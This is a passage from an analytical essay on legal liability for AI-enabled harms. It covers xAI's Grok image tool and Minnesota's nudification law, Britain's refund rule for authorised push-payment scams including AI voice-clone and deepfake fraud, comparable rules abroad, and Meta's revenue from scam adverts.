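The filter is the company's best choice whenever it expects doing nothing to cost between about $27 million and $1.76 billion a year in liability. In that range, liability leads the company to change its product and stay in business, an option that a dedicated nudify site doesn't have.

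A solvent company also considers the whole of an expected award, whereas Shavell's man with $30,000 ignores any part above that amount. MLex (2026) reported in August that SpaceX had already recorded $354 million for lawsuits that it would probably lose or settle and whose cost it could estimate. That total covers privacy and patent disputes as well as those over Grok, and equals only about four days' revenue.

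Very large penalties can still push a company to withdraw a tool, at least locally. Minnesota's nudification law allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation. If the state accounts for 1% of the $176 million that the image tool earns with its filter, the tool earns $1.76 million there. If the filter misses four pictures there in a year, the fines could reach $2 million. The company would then have reason to switch the tool off in Minnesota, even for people who only want to remove a stranger from a holiday photo.

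xAI told the court that it would do something like this. It sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and said it would have "no practical choice but to restrict Grok Imagine's image-editing features", according to Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*. (Grok Imagine is the chatbot's image tool.) The US Justice Department filed a statement largely supporting the company's free-speech arguments, Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported. The trial judge refused to block the law in September. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region suspended it while the case continues, in a single sentence that gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

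### Bad publicity and legal threats

The company made its two best-known changes on 9 and 14 January, before the San José class action and long before any state sued. Damages cannot have been the immediate reason, though its lawyers surely saw the suits coming. The backlash is a better explanation, but governments were announcing bans and investigations in the same weeks, so the company may have acted as much from fear of being shut out of whole countries as from embarrassment.

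Publicity brought changes within days, which no lawsuit has managed, but it seems to have fixed only part of the problem. Engadget reported that Grok still let users undress people after the company introduced its new measures, and the paywall on X was a strange response to a scandal about consent. Unlike a newspaper, a judge in Virginia or Oregon could order the company to test the filter and report the results, and could punish it for a false report.

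The clearest evidence that law alone affects Grok is xAI's statement about Minnesota, which came more than six months after the scandal. But xAI was asking a judge to suspend the law, so it had reason to exaggerate the burden. A tester could have checked by sending Grok the same synthetic photo and the same requests from Minnesota and Wisconsin in August and September, while the law was in force, and again in October, after the appeals court suspended it. If Grok refused more often in Minnesota only while the law was in force, the threat of fines would be the likely reason, since people in both states read the same news. The test would be easy to run if the court lets the law take effect again, as long as someone starts collecting Grok's answers before then.

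## What happens when banks and platforms must pay for scams

Unlike xAI, British banks already pay for harm that strangers do through their services. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to criminals. Scams are therefore a good test of how intermediaries behave when they bear the loss, and of whether criminals then earn less.

### Cloned voices and fake celebrities

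Generative AI helps scammers pose as people their victims trust. A scammer can take a short recording of someone's voice, often from social media, use software to make the voice say whatever he types, and then phone the person's parents to ask for bail money. Companies fall for similar tricks. In 2024 it emerged that an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong had paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues.

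Fake celebrity videos usually lead to an investment scam. A social media advert shows a well-known person praising a trading scheme, anyone who responds gets a call from an "adviser", and a website shows invented profits until the customer tries to withdraw them. In March 2025 the Guardian reported on a call-centre operation in Georgia that had taken about $35 million from some 6,000 people, or nearly $6,000 each on average. Its adverts included fakes of the British consumer journalist Martin Lewis.

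National figures are larger but don't separate out scams that used AI. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade association, puts losses to investment scams at £221.5 million in 2025, 40% more than the year before. The association sorts scams into eight types, none defined by the use of AI, and all the British figures below also cover scams with and without AI. In a foreword to the report, two companies that sell fraud detection write that criminals also use deepfakes to pass identity checks when they open bank accounts. If so, AI helps criminals collect the money as well as ask for it.

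### The British rule, step by step

Banks already had to refund customers when a thief used their card or password. They had no such duty when customers sent the money themselves, in what the industry calls an authorised push payment. Many large banks had joined a voluntary code and returned 68% of these losses in 2023, while firms outside it returned 17%.

Suppose a woman sends £6,000 to a fake investment firm. Under the rule of October 2024:

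1. She reports the scam to her bank within 13 months of her last payment.
2. The bank checks that the rule covers the payment. The payer must be an individual, a very small business or a charity, and the money must have gone to another UK account through Faster Payments, which carries most British bank transfers, or CHAPS, which carries large ones.
3. The bank checks for two exceptions. It can refuse if she was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, or if she is lying about the scam.
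4. It refunds her within five business days, though it can stop the clock to ask questions. It may keep up to £100, so she gets at least £5,900.
5. It collects half of the refund, £2,950, from the bank that received the money.

A bank can't use the negligence exception or keep the £100 if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

Banks have to refund at most £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (2024), which wrote the rule, still gave the maximum as £415,000 in slides from March 2024. It lowered the cap shortly before the rule began, after hearing concerns that large claims could threaten some payment firms' solvency. The lower cap makes little difference to most victims because it covers more than 99% of claims and 95% of the money, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned.

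The rule does not cover card payments, transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a person's own accounts. It also excludes disputes with genuine traders and payments for unlawful purposes. The cryptocurrency gap matters most in fake investment scams, because a scammer can tell the victim to buy cryptocurrency at an ordinary exchange and send it on.

### What victims got back

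In the rule's first 18 months, customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified. Banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). That figure excludes losses the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics, which counted nearly all confirmed scams from consumers' accounts over Faster Payments, found that banks returned 65% of losses, up from 54% before the rule.

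Banks had warned that refunds would make customers careless. They rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but that is weak evidence against the warning, because some banks told Frontier Economics that carelessness is hard to prove. A better reason to doubt the warning is that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and people who don't know about refunds won't become careless because of them. The share of cases rejected for carelessness ranged from zero at some firms to more than a quarter at one, according to Frontier's *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), a set of slides on the study.

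### Did scams become rarer?

UK Finance reports that losses to authorised scams rose by 19% in 2025, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million, and cases rose by 7% to 248,070. In the first half of 2026, losses were £316 million, 22% higher than a year earlier, and cases rose by 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). But Frontier found that the value of scams sent by Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, after the rule began.

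Most of the disagreement comes from how the two date scams. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, whereas Frontier counts it when the victim pays. If a man put money into a fake fund in June 2024 and discovered the fraud in December 2025, his loss adds to UK Finance's total for the period after the rule, although the scam happened before it. One firm that represents victims found that investment scams take 18 months on average to come to light. Frontier therefore counted only scams that victims reported within a few months of paying, so that scams from before and after the rule had the same time to be reported. UK Finance (2026) correctly replied that dating scams by payment gives an incomplete picture, because Frontier's method misses most investment scams.

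The delay can't explain all of the rise. Someone who pays for a concert ticket or a used phone that never arrives usually finds out within weeks. Losses to these purchase scams rose 20% in 2025 to £118.1 million, and were £66 million in the first half of 2026. Frontier's own figures, which end in September 2025, also show the number of scam payments rising again that spring and summer, mostly in small amounts. The rule seems to have reduced large losses for a time without stopping the growth of small ones.

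It is also hard to prove that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every bank at once, leaving none for comparison. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Frontier reads this as a response to liability, since the worst firms had the most to lose. Some of the difference may be chance, because a firm with an unusually bad year tends to do better in the next. The interviews are more persuasive, because banks and payment firms had little reason to praise a rule that costs them money. They told Frontier that the prospect of paying had led them to spend more on fraud checks or to spend sooner.

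The extra checks and paperwork cost the industry an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. That is less than the £73 million fall in scams, provided the scams did not move elsewhere.

### Where the money went instead

The rule gives criminals a reason to ask for payment by routes it doesn't cover. The cryptocurrency figures in this table come from Frontier's scaled-up survey of 13 firms, and the rest come from UK Finance.

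| Type of loss | 2023 | 2025 | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam payments by Faster Payments | £380.2m | £460.9m | Mostly |
| Scam payments abroad | £25.9m | £69.6m | No |
| Scam payments within one bank | £2.6m | £9.2m | No |
| Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges | About £59m | About £153m | No |
| Stolen cards and card details | £551.3m | £594.9m | No, but banks refund nearly all of it |

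Losses on transfers abroad are the clearest sign of displacement. They were stable from 2020 to 2023, then more than doubled in two years. Frontier estimates that consumers' share of them grew by £39 million a year, more than half of the £73 million fall. If the rule caused all of that growth, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the rule's benefits and costs roughly cancel out, with a net result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the rule was worthwhile, because scams would probably have grown without it.

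Losses through cryptocurrency grew by more, but they began rising in spring 2023, well before the rule, and cryptocurrency scams were growing anyway. Frontier's count of Faster Payments scams already includes many of these payments, so subtracting them from the £73 million would count them twice. The consumer group Which? (2026) highlighted the rise in transfers within the same bank, but these transfers involve little money so far.

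There is no good evidence that scams have moved to cards. Losses from stolen cards barely changed in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 losses from all fraud without the customer's permission fell by 2% and the number of cases fell by 17%. However, these figures measure theft of card details, so they would not include victims who chose to pay a scammer by card.

### Rules that reach platforms

British banks complain that they pay for scams that start somewhere else. Their trade body, UK Finance, found that 66% of cases in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text message. Online cases tend to be small and made up only 32% of losses. In the first half of 2026, online platforms and phone networks each accounted for 33% of losses. These shares come from what victims told their banks, and UK Finance's members would save money if platforms had to contribute. Still, a bank usually sees only the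 payment, while a platform can see the advert, the account that bought it and everyone who clicked.

In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the Payment Systems Regulator promises to report in December 2026 on the platforms that fraudsters use most, and to consult on collecting that information every year. It plans to announce its decisions in May 2027. Naming platforms may embarrass them, but none of these measures would make them pay for scams.

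| Place | Who may have to pay | When they pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Both banks, half each | For nearly every scam the rule covers | In force since October 2024 |
| European Union | Banks, and platforms that ignore a warning | When a criminal poses as the bank, or a company neglects its duties | Agreed in November 2025, does not yet apply |
| Singapore | Banks, then phone companies | When they breach a listed duty in a phishing case | In force since December 2024 |
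| Australia | Banks, phone companies and platforms | When they fail to take reasonable steps against scams | Act passed in February 2025, in force industry by industry |

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation comes closest to making platforms share the cost of scams. A bank will have to fully refund customers who are scammed by someone impersonating it, and can recover that money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up. The largest platforms must also check that financial services advertisers are licensed, which should stop many fake celebrity investment adverts before anyone sees them. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states settled the main terms in November 2025, but companies will have a long transition period to comply. In June 2026 Phoebe Seers of Reuters still described Britain as the only country that requires refunds for these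 scams.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework is narrower, covering only phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing login details and then moves the money himself. If the bank breached one of its duties, such as sending an alert for each payment, it bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block scam texts, the phone company pays. If neither is at fault, the customer bears the loss. The framework gives nothing to someone who sends money to a fake celebrity's fund. It also excludes platforms, against which Singapore uses a separate criminal law. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to do more about scammers on Facebook who pose as public officials, or face a fine of up to S$1 million.

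Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires companies to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, with fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. To get money back, a victim has to complain and show that the company fell short, which is much harder than showing a British bank a record of the payment. The duties bind an industry only once the government designates it, and the Treasury was still consulting on the designations for banks, phone companies and platforms at the end of 2025.

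### What a scam advert is worth to Meta

In November 2025 Reuters published figures from Meta's internal documents. In late 2024 Meta had projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Its platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher prices to deter them, but this also meant it earned more from each advert they still bought.

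According to one document, scam adverts with the highest legal risk, such as those that impersonate a public figure or a brand, brought Meta $3.5 billion every six months. The document concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said the true figure was lower but did not give it. He added that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Meta also planned to reduce the share of its income from these adverts. But even if the true income was half the $16 billion estimate, it would still be several times the expected fines.

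Making platforms pay for losses would change that calculation far more than occasional fines. Suppose a suspected scammer spends $1,000 on a platform's adverts, and his victims will lose $20,000 if the suspicion is right. With no liability, the platform earns $1,000 either way. If it had to repay a third of any losses, it would owe about $6,700 for a scam, so running the adverts would be profitable only if the chance of fraud were below 15%, compared with the 95% threshold Meta used for a ban.

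By the same calculation, the platform would reject every advert that looks 15% likely to be a scam, even though 85% of those adverts are honest. The EU's rule largely avoids this because a platform owes nothing until it knows about a particular scam. Under that rule, however, the first victims have no claim against the platform, and the scammer can replace the advert after each warning.

### Why a refund rule would not fit nudify tools

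Scam victims have good reason to report the payment, because that is how they get their money back. The bank knows the exact amount, so nobody has to argue about how to value the harm. Nearly all the British data exist because victims ask for refunds.

If lawmakers applied the British rule to nudify sites, banks would refund the buyers, who rarely have a complaint. The women in the pictures would receive nothing, and no bank has any record of what they lost. Even a buyer cheated by a site might not get a refund, because the rule excludes payments for unlawful purposes.

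The sums are also too small to change a bank's behaviour. Half of a $10 credit purchase is $5, less than the cost of a phone call about the merchant. A law could instead set a fixed amount for each image, as Illinois did with $1,000 for mugshot removal fees, but the victim would have to find out which site made the image and which company took the payment. It would be simpler to charge the seller's bank or processor a fixed sum for each nudify account that a test purchase uncovers. Nobody would have to estimate the harm in dollars, and a $10,000 charge would exceed the fees from most small merchants.

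The half of the British rule that makes the receiving bank pay is more useful against nudify tools. It gave banks a reason to look for customers who collect money for criminals, and the worst banks then received much less of that money. A payment app that already searches for scammers' accounts could also look, at little extra cost, for dealers who collect nudify payments through their personal accounts.
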